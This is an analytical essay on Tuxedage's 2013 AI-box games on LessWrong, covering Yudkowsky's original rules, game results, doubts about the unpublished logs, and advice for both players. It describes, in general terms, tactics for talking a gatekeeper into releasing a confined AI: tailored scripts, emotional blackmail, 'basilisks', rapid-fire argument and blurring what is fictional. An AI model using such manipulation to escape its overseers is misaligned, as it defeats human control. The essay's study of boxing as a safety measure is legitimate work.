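# Tuxedage's 2013 AI-box games and what they show about boxing an AI

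## The AI-box game before 2013

The AI-box game, also called the AI-box experiment, is a role-play for two people who talk only by typed messages. The AI player acts as an artificial intelligence whose makers keep it on a sealed computer. The gatekeeper can release the AI and wins by not doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, devised the game in 2002 to settle an argument. Tuxedage posts on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and is known there for playing the game. In 2013 Tuxedage played a series of games, reported the wins and losses, and published revised rules with advice for both sides.

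### Boxing, and the objection to it

AI boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text that a human reads. If people built a machine far more intelligent than any person and didn't know whether it was safe to release, they could cut it off from every network, leave it a single text terminal, and still benefit from it. *Reflections on being an AI in a box* (Garret, 2008) gives a cure for cancer and a better macroeconomic system as examples of what they might ask for. An AI that its builders confine and use only to answer questions is called an Oracle AI.

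A boxed AI is useful only if it has a channel to a human who reads what it writes. Anyone who just wants to imprison an AI can store it on a hard drive and never run it, as one poster remarked in Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*. Yudkowsky's objection to boxing concerns the human reader.

Yudkowsky's page *The AI-Box Experiment* opens with an imagined dialogue that sets out the objection to boxing an AI. One speaker proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to the original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second speaker replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would persuade the programmers to let it out however good the hardware was, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker cannot see how talk alone could make anyone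 open the box against their will. The second answers that the AI would make them want to open it. The first insists that a person can always say no, and cannot imagine anything the AI could say that would change this.

Yudkowsky finds that defence weak. People who cannot think of an argument that would persuade them have learned only that they failed to find one, and a better searcher might succeed. Someone who feels certain of holding firm has no particular reason to be impressed by this, so Yudkowsky proposed a bet in which he would play the AI. If an ordinary human could persuade a determined gatekeeper in an evening, the gatekeeper would have little reason to feel confident of resisting something much cleverer.

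Michael Wiik, a mailing-list reader, called the game ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky (2002) gave the narrow answer in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that it was meant to prove certain people wrong. They had said that they would build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them of its good intentions, and that nothing it said could sway them otherwise. The game therefore tests a claim people make about their own minds. Yudkowsky's page describes the results as "anecdotal evidence", which seems about right.

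### The Yudkowsky rules

On 6 July 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) posted *AI-Box Experiments* to the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for transhumanists. He said he had played the game twice and linked to a suggested protocol based on the experience. Most later players have started from this protocol, known as the Yudkowsky rules.

Before play, the two parties agree on a minimum time. Yudkowsky recommends two hours on the original page, but later summaries, including the gatekeeper's account *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, give this as a fixed rule. The gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI player for the agreed time, and the AI player cannot lose before it runs out except by conceding. Play continues after that if the AI player can get the gatekeeper to go on talking, so a gatekeeper who has already done enough to win can still keep talking out of curiosity and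 lose.

Within the fiction, the AI can make the gatekeeper any promise or threat, but the person playing the AI may not offer the other player real money or threaten them outside the game. The only real stake is whatever the two players agreed on beforehand.

To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, and neither does a partial escape within the story. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for some advanced device from the AI may realistically have doomed the world, but the AI player has not won until the gatekeeper decides to let the AI go. Yudkowsky explained to Wiik that the gatekeeper has to send the message announcing the release, so an AI player could cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent "shows something in itself".

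Another rule lets the AI player supply facts about the game's scenario. Without it, a gatekeeper could stall for two hours by demanding a cure for cancer, which no human player can produce. Under the rule, the AI player can say "Here is the cure," and both parties treat it as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper wants to inspect the AI's source code, the AI player reports the results.

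On LessWrong, Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, objected that this rule lets a player declare a text that takes over the gatekeeper's mind, so the AI wins within seconds and nobody learns anything. The best reply came from a commenter, Oscar_Cunningham, who suggested reading the rule as covering only what both players agree such an AI could produce. A gatekeeper who doubts that words can take over a mind then need not accept that the text has done so. This reading also fits the requirement that the release be voluntary, since a gatekeeper who merely accepts a declared defeat has not decided to release the AI. Timwi also worried that Yudkowsky might have won by threatening to ruin his opponent's actual life, but the rules ban real-world pressure.

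The gatekeeper has great freedom. They may resist by "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced, even dropping out of character", so long as they do not stop talking. They can answer every message with "no", or say that there is no AI and that they want their ten dollars. Tuxedage later restricted this freedom, which LessWrong posters had already argued about, for example under lessdazed's post *ai box role plays*. One prospective AI player there refused to face an opponent who only wanted to win a role-playing game. The player argued that a real gatekeeper could be persuaded if releasing the AI looked better than keeping it in, whereas someone bent on winning would ignore every consequence inside the story. The would-be gatekeeper quoted the rule back and said that a real gatekeeper ought to be bent on winning. This is a correct reading of the Yudkowsky rules, but it is unclear what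 such a game would test.

Finally, neither party may ever reveal more than the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from reading the full log of the conversation and concluding that the AI player's approach would not have worked on them. The secrecy has contributed to suspicion of the results ever since.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky's first opponent was Nathan Russell, in March 2002. Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 if the AI had stayed in the box, but Russell let it out. The next opponent was David McFadzean, a better-known figure in the same circle. He had heard about Russell's defeat and did not think it proved anything. When asked whether even a transhuman AI could persuade him, McFadzean thought about it seriously and said he could not imagine what it would say. They played in July for $20, and he also let the AI out.

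The game was meant for people like these two gatekeepers. But outsiders couldn't check how firm their resolve was, and a reader of the mailing list soon suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before play and offer reasons for keeping the AI in, so that everyone could see the strength of the gatekeeper's commitment. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

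The next three games were played for higher stakes. People had begun to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could talk his way out. The gatekeeper now stood to lose a large sum by releasing the AI, whereas Russell and McFadzean had only stood to gain a small one by keeping it in. The new challengers struck Yudkowsky as curious rather than sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail against them. The money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher who meant to be indifferent to the stake, let him out, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not.

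| Gatekeeper | When | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10, payable by Yudkowsky if he failed | AI win |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20, payable by Yudkowsky if he failed | AI win |
| Carl Shulman | Between 2002 and 2008 | Far larger, payable by the gatekeeper on release | AI win |
| Russell Wallace | Between 2002 and 2008 | Far larger, payable by the gatekeeper on release | Gatekeeper win |
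| D. Alex | Between 2002 and 2008 | Far larger, payable by the gatekeeper on release | Gatekeeper win |

Yudkowsky stopped playing after the second loss. He said he stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and both the desperation and the losing left him wrecked for that day and the next.

Yudkowsky has said very little about how he won the other three games. He says he used no clever trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way". Garret, who later talked with him, came to believe that Yudkowsky made a straightforward argument that releasing the AI would be a good thing, and made it well enough to persuade the gatekeeper even though he did not accept it himself. Nobody has confirmed this guess.

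### Other players

In October 2008 Yudkowsky invited others to take over. Plenty of people wanted to be the gatekeeper, but hardly anybody wanted to be the AI, and even fewer thought they could win as the AI. He asked gatekeepers to state in advance whether they thought a human could persuade them, and whether they thought a transhuman AI could. He also asked players to announce each game and its bet before playing, so that there would be some idea of the statistics even if some games fell through. Players left a patchier record than following this advice would have produced.

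Ron Garret, the blogger with the theory about "the hard way", played the AI that same month. Garret is an amateur magician, and he treated the game as improvised drama because he thought a gatekeeper who was only reasoning would never have cause to say yes. He gave his AI a name, a personality and a long backstory, tried to play on his opponent's emotions, and did his best to feel the desire to escape. The two-hour game drained him, and the gatekeeper did not let him out. He was still convinced that a transhuman AI would have no trouble escaping, and that he would probably win eventually if he kept trying. In a later comment, he conceded that he had failed by the only objective measure available.

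A more careful attempt took place on 22 January 2012, when lessdazed played the AI against another LessWrong poster, Normal_Anomaly, for 50 points of karma, the score that readers award each other on the site. Before the game, Normal_Anomaly recorded more than 80 percent confidence that no human could win as the AI, and more than 30 percent confidence that no transhuman AI could. The AI stayed in the box, but the result was unclear because Normal_Anomaly's decision depended on facts about the AI's origins that nobody had settled in advance, and the two players agreed to halve the wager. Afterwards, Normal_Anomaly's confidence that no human could win had risen slightly to 85 percent, while confidence that no transhuman AI could win had dropped below 10 percent. Normal_Anomaly added that in a real case there was "a good chance I'd have lost". The AI player's loss therefore had roughly the effect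 on at least one person that Yudkowsky wanted his wins to have.

Early in 2012, MileyCyrus played the AI against Dorikka as gatekeeper. The AI did not get out, and Dorikka published the whole conversation in *ai box log*, which almost nobody else had done. Other games never started. One gatekeeper, who put the chance of losing to any human at under one percent, found only one person willing to play. The gatekeeper repeatedly stayed up on Skype until two in the morning over about two weeks, but the opponent never made contact.

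All of these AI players lost, but an earlier report describes much more success. In July 2002, within weeks of Yudkowsky's second win, a post on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, described a series of games by a different AI player. A LessWrong commenter who seems to have read the post recalled that the gatekeepers were probably outsiders to the community and that all but one released the AI. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian who held that artificial intelligence was immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. The player had tried various kinds of AI, including completely honest ones, and the unfriendly ones got out faster on average. If this is accurate, it is by far the best record anyone had achieved. But the player was reporting their own games, the commenter called their own memory "extremely fallible", and gatekeepers with no prior interest in the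 question may have cared much less about refusing than McFadzean did.

The series was obscure enough that Tuxedage apparently had not heard of it. In September 2013, Tuxedage reported a win as the AI and believed it to be "the only other non-Eliezer victory". Under the post, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage asked readers to prove this wrong if they could. They did, and Tuxedage added a link to one earlier AI victory by somebody else.

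## Tuxedage's games of 2013 and their results

Tuxedage's 2013 series of games began in January with a defeat, after which Tuxedage swore never to play again. The AI win that Tuxedage announced in September came in the third game, and at least five more games followed before the end of the year.

### The January defeat

In January Tuxedage played the AI against MixedNuts, also known as Leotal, who kept the AI in the box. The game apparently followed the Yudkowsky rules, because Tuxedage wrote replacement rules only after playing a second game. SoundLogic, a later opponent, said the game took six hours and that he didn't know how MixedNuts had lasted.

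MixedNuts expected a battle of wits for bragging rights, and said afterwards that this was entirely the wrong way to think about it. Tuxedage found a weakness that MixedNuts knew he had but had never expected to matter in a game, so MixedNuts had no defence ready. MixedNuts won, but he found the experience emotionally wrecking and did not expect to play gatekeeper again soon. He guessed that it had been even harder on Tuxedage.

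Tuxedage gave "incredibly frustrating weird mental states" after losing as the reason for the vow to quit. But the defeat also convinced Tuxedage that escape was "ridiculously easy", far easier than most people assumed. This is a strange conclusion to draw from a loss, and Tuxedage admitted that it would be bad to keep asserting it without a win to support it.

### Two wins, one of them as gatekeeper

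About seven months later Tuxedage played twice more. The first opponent was Fjoelsvider, a regular on LessWrong's chat channel who believed that an AI could escape easily and wanted to test this by playing the AI. Tuxedage played the gatekeeper this time, unprepared and under the Yudkowsky rules. Halfway through, Tuxedage began to wonder whether a gatekeeper could do more than wait for time to run out, and apparently suggested this to a third person on the channel, who strongly supported it. (Tuxedage's own rules would soon forbid gatekeepers to chat with other people during play.) Tuxedage then persuaded Fjoelsvider to stay in the box. Fjoelsvider conceded after 7,066 words and an hour and twenty minutes of a possible two hours.

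Tuxedage's win as gatekeeper has no bearing on whether a boxed AI can escape. Gatekeepers nearly always win, and Tuxedage advises them that they should win by default. Only one of the two wins in the report's title, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, was as the AI, and the other was as gatekeeper.

Tuxedage's win as the AI was against SoundLogic, another member of the channel, who had played gatekeeper before and never lost. SoundLogic couldn't imagine what argument might persuade him, called this a "glaring hole in my knowledge", and offered Tuxedage $20 to play and $40 more for a win. The game ran for about two hours and 12,000 words under the new Tuxedage ruleset, which required the gatekeeper to pay attention and reply. The winnings went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

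Tuxedage had spent hours preparing a script but was so nervous during play that typing became difficult. About midway through the game, Tuxedage dropped a planned line of attack and improvised another. SoundLogic later said that he had been close to giving in to the planned attack, and that the improvised one broke his immersion, the sense that the fictional situation was real. He still released the AI, before Tuxedage had used the tactic saved for last.

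Afterwards the two talked for nearly as long as the game had lasted, partly so that Tuxedage could make sure SoundLogic was all right. When Tuxedage described the unused tactic, SoundLogic said it would have worked if done properly. He added that he would probably have forgiven Tuxedage eventually but would have stayed upset for a long time.

SoundLogic thought the manipulation was well worth $40. When a reader asked whether he still endorsed releasing the AI, he was unsure at first, but after a fair bit of thought he said he didn't. He also rejected the suggestion that it had been a momentary lapse, since the state had lasted quite a while. He said Tuxedage had perhaps induced a "let the AI out of the box phase" in him. A real boxed AI would not need such a phase to last any longer than his did.

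### Two losses in September

The report of the win brought many challengers. A reader called Alexei described it as "weak sauce" and said it was not that hard to say no. Tuxedage had asked for $150 a game and another $150 for a win, hoping to put people off, and raised this to $300 and $450 as the offers came in. But Tuxedage also wanted a few more games to find out whether skill or luck had beaten SoundLogic, and so played the two highest bidders, losing to both. Each bidder paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if the AI got out.

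Alexei was the first of the two. Their game lasted exactly two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Beforehand, he had shared Timwi's worry that the AI player could win too easily by inventing facts, such as a mathematical algorithm that compelled him to open the box. The players tried patching the rules, in one case by making the AI a computer that the gatekeeper had found in the desert, but the patches grew into an unwieldy set of rules. They eventually let Alexei decide the facts instead. He could declare that the AI's makers had ignored safety and that the AI was almost certainly unfriendly. If the AI player appealed to people dying outside the box, he could answer that nobody dies in this world.

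Tuxedage refused to use this as an excuse, because he had expected the change to make only a marginal difference. Alexei was convinced that he would have lost without it. Alexei's view seems better supported, because he had realised while preparing that he might feel compelled to release an AI if the backstory said its makers had taken impossibly good care over safety. He asked for the amendment to protect himself against such a backstory.

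Tuxedage put more of the blame on having misread Alexei. The two had dealt with each other before. Tuxedage normally played only strangers, for fear of losing friends, but made an exception because of the stakes. Alexei was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much good they do overall, and had strong feelings about friendly AI. Tuxedage also thought him unable to keep his beliefs separate from one another, and expected these traits to make winning easy. Some of the methods Tuxedage chose on this basis worked less well than planned. It also helped Alexei that he knew something of how Tuxedage operated.

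Tuxedage's last complaint was about time. Alexei had a commitment and left as soon as the agreed period ended, so Tuxedage could not keep him talking. Tuxedage suspected that a longer game would have ended in a win, and decided that future gatekeepers should keep four hours free. The other results give little support to that suspicion. Tuxedage lost the two longest games on record, against MixedNuts and the next gatekeeper, and SoundLogic gave in within about two hours.

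That next gatekeeper asked to remain anonymous. The game lasted five hours and 17,000 words, under the Tuxedage ruleset without Alexei's amendment, and Tuxedage called the opponent "the hardest gatekeeper I've played". Unlike most gatekeepers, who had waited passively for the AI to persuade them, he had read the earlier reports, knew how far Tuxedage relied on a script, and came with deceptive tactics to disrupt it. By the time Tuxedage fully understood the trick, the game was nearly over and much of the effort had gone into the wrong methods. Together the players wrote about 57 words a minute, compared with roughly 100 in the game with SoundLogic, which fits Tuxedage's complaint of a broken rhythm. Tuxedage kept the gatekeeper talking with statements he couldn't ignore, but the loss of immersion weakened the later attacks.

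The gatekeeper described a closer game. He had planned to steer the conversation towards things he would never take seriously, and for a long time this mostly worked. Then Tuxedage used what the gatekeeper called a very major and creative exploit, which forced him to care personally about the discussion, though he was clear that it was nothing like a real-life threat. He recognised the exploit just before it was too late, and thought there was a large chance he would have given in if Tuxedage had published less about the earlier games. Tuxedage agreed that the hints he had published kept him from winning. He was upset about that but didn't regret publishing them.

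Alexei enjoyed his game and called it a mind-trip. Tuxedage had put more work into it than into any earlier game, felt horrible after losing, and took days to recover. Tuxedage's explanation was that trying to damage another person's psyche had left Tuxedage open to damage in return.

### Stopping, and one more win

In the report on the two losses, published on 27 September, Tuxedage announced another retirement. Tuxedage disliked playing, did not understand why they kept returning to the game, and no longer found it interesting. Tuxedage cared about ethics, so it was hard to look for ways to win without regard to them, and doing so trained unpleasant habits of thought. Some of the tactics disgusted Tuxedage, although the rules allowed them all. Yudkowsky had given up for a similar reason. Tuxedage also expected worse odds in future games, since any intelligent gatekeeper could use the published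 reports to guess what Tuxedage would try.

To deter challengers, Tuxedage set a new price of $3,000 to play and another $3,000 for a win, hoping that nobody would agree to such a ridiculous sum. The earlier increase, also meant as a deterrent, had only selected the keenest bidders. Tuxedage was willing for the money to go to MIRI, so, as one reader noticed, anyone who already gave MIRI large sums could in effect play for free. Another reader started to work out how long it would take to save the money.

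By the end of December, Tuxedage had reported a win as the AI against another gatekeeper, who wished to remain anonymous, and gave a total record of three wins and three losses. The announcement didn't state the game's stakes or length, or include any testimony. The record covers the six games Tuxedage had reported by then, including the win as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, so Tuxedage had won two of five games as the AI.

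Tuxedage's updates to the January post do not add up to the same total. An update dated September records two more wins. The next, dated 30 December, adds two wins and two losses and again gives the record as three wins and three losses. Counting the original defeat, the games listed come to four wins and three losses.

The extra win may be a game played over Skype against a user called DEA7TH, which Tuxedage claimed to have won as the AI in a comment under the report on SoundLogic. If DEA7TH was a seventh opponent, the updates are consistent, and Tuxedage's record as the AI is three wins and three losses. It would also have been odd for Tuxedage to name DEA7TH in public if DEA7TH was the gatekeeper who wanted anonymity. But Tuxedage called the anonymous victory "a second game", which sounds more like a second win as the AI than a third. The record as the AI is therefore two wins in five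 games or three in six.

| Opponent | Tuxedage's role | Rules | Stakes | Length | Result for Tuxedage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts (Leotal) | AI | Apparently Yudkowsky rules | None reported | About six hours, according to SoundLogic | Loss |
| Fjoelsvider | Gatekeeper | Yudkowsky rules | None reported | 1 h 20 min, 7,066 words | Win, by concession |
| SoundLogic | AI | Tuxedage ruleset | $20 to play, $40 for a win | About 2 h, 12,000 words | Win |
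| Alexei | AI | Tuxedage ruleset, with the gatekeeper deciding the facts | $300 to play, $750 for a win | 2 h 30 min, 13,000 words | Loss |
| First anonymous gatekeeper | AI | Tuxedage ruleset | $300 to play, $750 for a win | 5 h, 17,000 words | Loss |
| Second anonymous gatekeeper | AI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Win |
| DEA7TH (possibly the same game as the previous one) | AI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Win |

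### Whether to believe the reports

Tuxedage published no logs. When a reader offered an extra $100 for a win with the full dialogue published, Tuxedage replied that it would take "truly absurd amounts of money", and that another game would probably cost less. By late September, Tuxedage would not release the logs at any price.

The main reason was the one Yudkowsky had given, that readers would decide the arguments could never have worked on them. A commenter, ArisKatsaris, added that a different gatekeeper might have faced a different tactic, so a reader who could resist the tactic in the log might still have lost to the same player. This is a fair point about Tuxedage in particular, who said that a high proportion of the arguments used on SoundLogic were tailored to him.

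But another commenter under Tuxedage's report replied that people can easily accept that an argument which doesn't move them would persuade somebody else, as they often do in politics. Someone may oppose dictatorship because power corrupts while privately believing that it would not corrupt them. A large and varied collection of arguments that plausibly work on somebody would therefore be a strong case against relying on human gatekeepers, even if each reader expected to resist them. That seems right, and it leaves more ordinary reasons for the secrecy. Tuxedage's methods depended on surprise, and some were unpleasant enough that neither player might want them made public.

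D_Alex, who, judging by the name, was the same person who had beaten Yudkowsky, theorized less charitably that Tuxedage was embarrassed in retrospect by how weak the AI's argument was, and that the same was true of the players in every other game who withheld the log. This could be true without anyone having lied, because an argument that looks weak on the page may still have worked on a tired person after two hours of pressure.

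Other readers suspected fabrication. One reader of the January post reasoned that Tuxedage wanted people to believe gatekeepers fail, and so was more likely lying than not. In September, another could not imagine two healthy people upsetting each other so badly through a text window, and leaned towards thinking it was all invented. Someone who knew Tuxedage from the chat channel put the odds against fabrication at 100,000 to one or better. A third reader objected that they would not give such odds even on a person they had known intimately for years.

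Those odds do look silly, but the results still make outright invention unlikely. Someone inventing evidence for the power of talk would probably not invent three defeats, two of them just after a success that had brought fame and offers of money. Three of the opponents, MixedNuts, SoundLogic and Alexei, also posted on LessWrong themselves, and Alexei had publicly mocked the game before he paid to play it.

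Someone other than the two players also read the logs of two games. MixedNuts read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that it followed the rules. Alexei did the same for the first anonymous game, adding that it was real and in the spirit of the experiment. If both were honest, long conversations of the kind described took place, ended as Tuxedage reported, and contained no offers of real money or real-world threats. This would rule out at least the cruder versions of one commenter's theory that successful AI players were using some form of real-world blackmail.

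The checks establish less than an outsider would want. Someone reading a log cannot tell what the players said to each other elsewhere, or whether they had agreed on the ending. Both checkers were former opponents of Tuxedage, and Tuxedage described MixedNuts only as a "sorta independent authority". Neither could see why the gatekeeper acted as he did. There was no comparable check of the second anonymous game or the game against DEA7TH, so only one of Tuxedage's wins as the AI is supported by both the gatekeeper's testimony and a third party who read the log.

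Even in that game, SoundLogic's motive is open to doubt. One reader suggested that he had let the AI out out of respect for a good performance, since it cost him so little. Tuxedage had tried to head off suspicions of collusion by pointing out that the two were strangers, that regulars on the channel had seen them arrange the game, and that the winnings went to MIRI, so nobody could quietly hand the money back. The donation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the players chose MIRI together, and giving $40 to a cause you like is a small loss. SoundLogic's own account is stronger evidence. He described a lasting change in what he wanted to do, which he later disowned, and this does not sound like someone who let the AI out as a courtesy.

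Tuxedage also questioned the praise from the gatekeepers who had won. They might have been impressed by real skill, or by "post-purchase rationalization" they might have been praising the experience because they had paid for it. Alexei and the first anonymous gatekeeper had each paid $300, and both said the money was well spent. MixedNuts, for whom no fee was reported, gave the bleakest account.

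## Tuxedage's rules, method and advice, and their later use

### The rule changes

Tuxedage's new rules give the gatekeeper less freedom than the Yudkowsky rules do. Under the old rules, a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading any of them, or look at Facebook and chat with other people during the game. Tuxedage thought that typing "k" went against the spirit of the game and that multitasking broke immersion, so the new rules require the gatekeeper to read what the AI writes, consider it and reply, and to do nothing else until the game is over.

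Many of the other rules come from Yudkowsky's, including the gatekeeper's freedom to drop out of character. A gatekeeper who releases the AI cannot reverse the decision or argue that the AI player's methods should not count. LessWrong players understood the rules to mean that a gatekeeper who leaves before time is up also loses.

Tuxedage described the changes as "marginally more advantageous to the AI", because they removed the worst things a gatekeeper could do. Tuxedage expected to have beaten SoundLogic under either set of rules, and thought the changes would make very little difference against other opponents. SoundLogic agreed that they only closed a few loopholes, and said he would have kept reading anyway out of curiosity. Another reader, Adele_L, added that people without curiosity were unlikely to play the game at all, much less pay for it. This is plausible for most volunteers,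 but the change is large for a gatekeeper who cares only about winning, since such a person could previously have won by typing one letter for two hours.

Some readers disliked the change. One objected that any sensible gatekeeping procedure would make things harder for the AI, so rules that help it are a step in the wrong direction. SoundLogic replied that nobody would build an AI in a box only to ignore it. Nornagest agreed that keeping both players in character could only make the game a better model, but doubted that a duty to consider every statement was worth the rules-lawyering it would cause among the kind of people who play. Another commenter wanted the gatekeeper to read everything but be free to answer "I don't want to talk about it" or say nothing.

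That last proposal looks like the best. SoundLogic's point is a good reason to make the gatekeeper read what the AI writes, but a much weaker reason to make them reply immediately, since people who built an AI for its answers could read them and come back the next day, or refuse to discuss its release at all.

Tuxedage also reminded AI players that the gatekeeper must reply to them, "but not vice versa". Years later, when a LessWrong user advertised for an opponent under these rules, a reader pointed out that the AI player could win by boredom, replying at random intervals while the gatekeeper had to wait. The reader expected to concede after half an hour in front of a blank screen. An AI player could also send two hours of insults or empty gossip. The same reader noticed that the AI player both sets the facts and speaks for an AI that may lie, and that the rules provide no way to tell which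 of these a given message is doing.

If the AI player wins because the gatekeeper left in disgust, the result shows only that people find it hard to keep talking to someone unpleasant. But the penalty for leaving also stops a gatekeeper with money at stake from quitting in the first minute and collecting. Players have suggested either scoring an early exit as a draw or letting the gatekeeper shut the AI down. In a shutdown, both players would lose something, but the gatekeeper would lose less than by releasing the AI. The shutdown option seems better, since the owners of a real boxed AI could presumably shut it down too.

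### How Tuxedage prepared for SoundLogic

Tuxedage began by researching the opponent, SoundLogic. The questions included whether SoundLogic was a utilitarian, and of what kind, what he thought about AI, and what might convince him that an AI was friendly. Much of the information came second-hand. Tuxedage used it to model how SoundLogic reasoned and to tailor the arguments to him.

Tuxedage then brainstormed for a few hours, over several sittings, and wrote a script of 30 to 40 possible approaches. Tuxedage listed the kinds as logical arguments, emotional blackmail, pleading, demanding and "basilisks", which is LessWrong slang for ideas that harm whoever thinks about them. Tuxedage estimated how long each approach would take and found that the game had time for seven or eight at most, so the selection mattered. The order mattered too, because Tuxedage wanted each approach to prepare for the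 next and kept the strongest for last. The strongest approach depended on the gatekeeper losing his sense of reality, so it needed a long build-up of immersion.

The script also made speed possible. Tuxedage planned to send arguments and contradictions so quickly that SoundLogic could not examine them carefully, and called this "a game of logical speed chess". The duty to reply helps because a gatekeeper composing an answer is not thinking about the previous message, and once the answer arrives the AI player can send the next item from the script. A gatekeeper who could just type "k" would have more time to think. Tuxedage acknowledged that the new rule aided the method, which makes it harder to accept that the rule made so little difference. Jiro, a commenter, took the duty to reply to mean only that a gatekeeper may not deliberately ignore the AI. On that reading, a gatekeeper could slow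 the game considerably without breaking any rule.

Tuxedage's improvised detour halfway through the game did more harm than wasting a few minutes, because it interrupted approaches that were meant to build on each other. SoundLogic gave in anyway, so either the script was strong enough to work despite a serious mistake, or it mattered less than Tuxedage believed. One game is not enough to tell which. Most of the tactics were refined versions of ones MixedNuts had resisted in January, so the choice of opponent may have mattered a good deal.

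Tuxedage seems to have had too much faith in the method. Five days before playing SoundLogic, Tuxedage put the chance of winning at 95 percent, and later called this overconfident despite the win. Tuxedage then gave 90 percent against Alexei, before the two agreed to change the rules, and 85 percent against the first anonymous gatekeeper. With those odds, Tuxedage should have expected to win nearly all of the three games, but won only one. The gatekeepers' forecasts were no better, since even one AI win would have been surprising if all three had been right. Alexei put his chance of losing at 2 percent and the anonymous gatekeeper below 1 percent, while SoundLogic started at 1 percent and moved to 10 after hearing stories about the earlier games.

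### Advice for the AI player

Tuxedage told AI players above all to write a script, because there is no time to think during the game. They should control the pace and treat the limited time as a disadvantage. Gatekeepers are best at answering arguments they already know, so the AI player should use unfamiliar ones and give them no time to work out a reply.

Tuxedage doubted that any easy trigger works on everybody, and advised looking for one, probably emotional, that works on the particular opponent. Tuxedage suspected that good novelists, who can make readers care about invented characters, would be much better at the game than most people who try it. Tuxedage also mentioned confusing the gatekeeper about which level of the fiction is real, but thought it dangerous to elaborate. A reader took this to be a way around a gatekeeper's advance commitment to refuse.

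Some of the tips conflict. In January Tuxedage had recommended both flattering the gatekeeper and considering personal insults, and a reader replied that the first insult would undo everything the flattery had gained. The tips make more sense as options for the player to choose from after studying the opponent.

### Advice for the gatekeeper

Tuxedage did not think gatekeepers needed help, because they should win by default and any exception is a "statistical anomaly", but still gave them detailed advice. A gatekeeper should commit before the game to keeping the AI in, whatever happens, and should keep repeating during play that they must not lose. This settles in advance whether release might be the right decision, which is the question the AI player wants to reopen.

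Tuxedage also advised gatekeepers to control the pace by asking questions and choosing the subject. People who defend their position at length get cornered further, so Tuxedage suggested giving half-hearted answers to hard questions and remembering that "illogic is on your side". This advice is in tension with rules that require the gatekeeper to consider what the AI says. Tuxedage evidently did not expect that making gatekeepers reply would produce a fair debate.

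Gatekeepers can also defend themselves by dropping out of character, and Tuxedage had never seen a ruleset that banned this. It undermines the immersion that the strongest of the scripted approaches depended on. Tuxedage also advised gatekeepers to resist sympathy for both the AI and the person playing it, who may be visibly tired or desperate to win.

Finally, gatekeepers should never play against friends. A friend knows more about them, can tailor arguments more closely and starts with their sympathy.

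The first anonymous gatekeeper's win is the best evidence for this advice, but he came so close to losing that controlling the subject was evidently not enough by itself.

### Later games

By autumn 2013 MixedNuts had won a second game as gatekeeper and was looking for more opponents. Tuxedage read the log and warned potential AI players that MixedNuts was "extremely ruthless". Neither mentioned which rules MixedNuts had used.

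In another game, under the Yudkowsky rules, a gatekeeper won by behaving like a bureaucracy. The AI player's proposals turned out to be outlawed, or the gatekeeper had to check with a colleague and came back with a clarifying question. Everything took about three times as long as the AI player expected. After two hours and twenty minutes, the AI had gained access to hospital databases and persuaded the gatekeeper to release nanobots into the atmosphere, but it was still formally in the box. The game is a good example of a gatekeeper setting the pace, though nothing suggests that the gatekeeper got the idea from Tuxedage.

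The clearest later success under the Tuxedage ruleset came in 2015. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) described winning as the AI against Tarwedge, a regular online role-play partner. pinkgothic expected to lose and had prepared only a rough order of arguments, nearly all of which could lead back to one main argument. To get into the role, pinkgothic played in a closet with a lamp, pillows and a bottle of Coke.

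Tarwedge had put the AI's chance of winning at zero. For about two hours he followed something very like Tuxedage's advice, asking so many questions that pinkgothic could hardly get to the prepared arguments. The rules required only the gatekeeper to reply. pinkgothic knew this but felt obliged to answer anyway, so the rule did little to help the AI player in this game. Tarwedge's serious role-playing seems to have mattered more, because it made it hard for him to step out of character. pinkgothic mainly appealed to compassion for the confined AI, and Tarwedge eventually ran out of reasons to refuse.

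Tarwedge released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed time. At the start, pinkgothic had announced that the AI would lose if it was still in the box when the time ran out. Under a literal reading of that rule, Tarwedge had already won but hadn't looked at the clock. The result stands under the usual rule that play continues for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.

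An acquaintance who reviewed the game accepted it as a win, with one reservation. Before play, pinkgothic had proposed a scenario in which Tarwedge ran the project and employed competent people to build the AI. The reviewer thought this might have made him trust the AI's design a little more, though probably not enough to decide the game. She and pinkgothic concluded that the rules should supply a neutral setting. Alexei had a similar concern in 2013.

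pinkgothic then published the log with Tarwedge's consent, apart from a stretch that the two had to reconstruct from memory after his computer restarted. Tuxedage had known of several public logs in 2013, but the gatekeeper won in all of them. The first commenter reacted partly as Yudkowsky had predicted, saying that they would never have done what Tarwedge did. But the same reader found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would release a boxed AI, which is the opposite of the complacency that secrecy was meant to prevent. Another reader still did not believe the result, though they accepted that the game seemed to be real.

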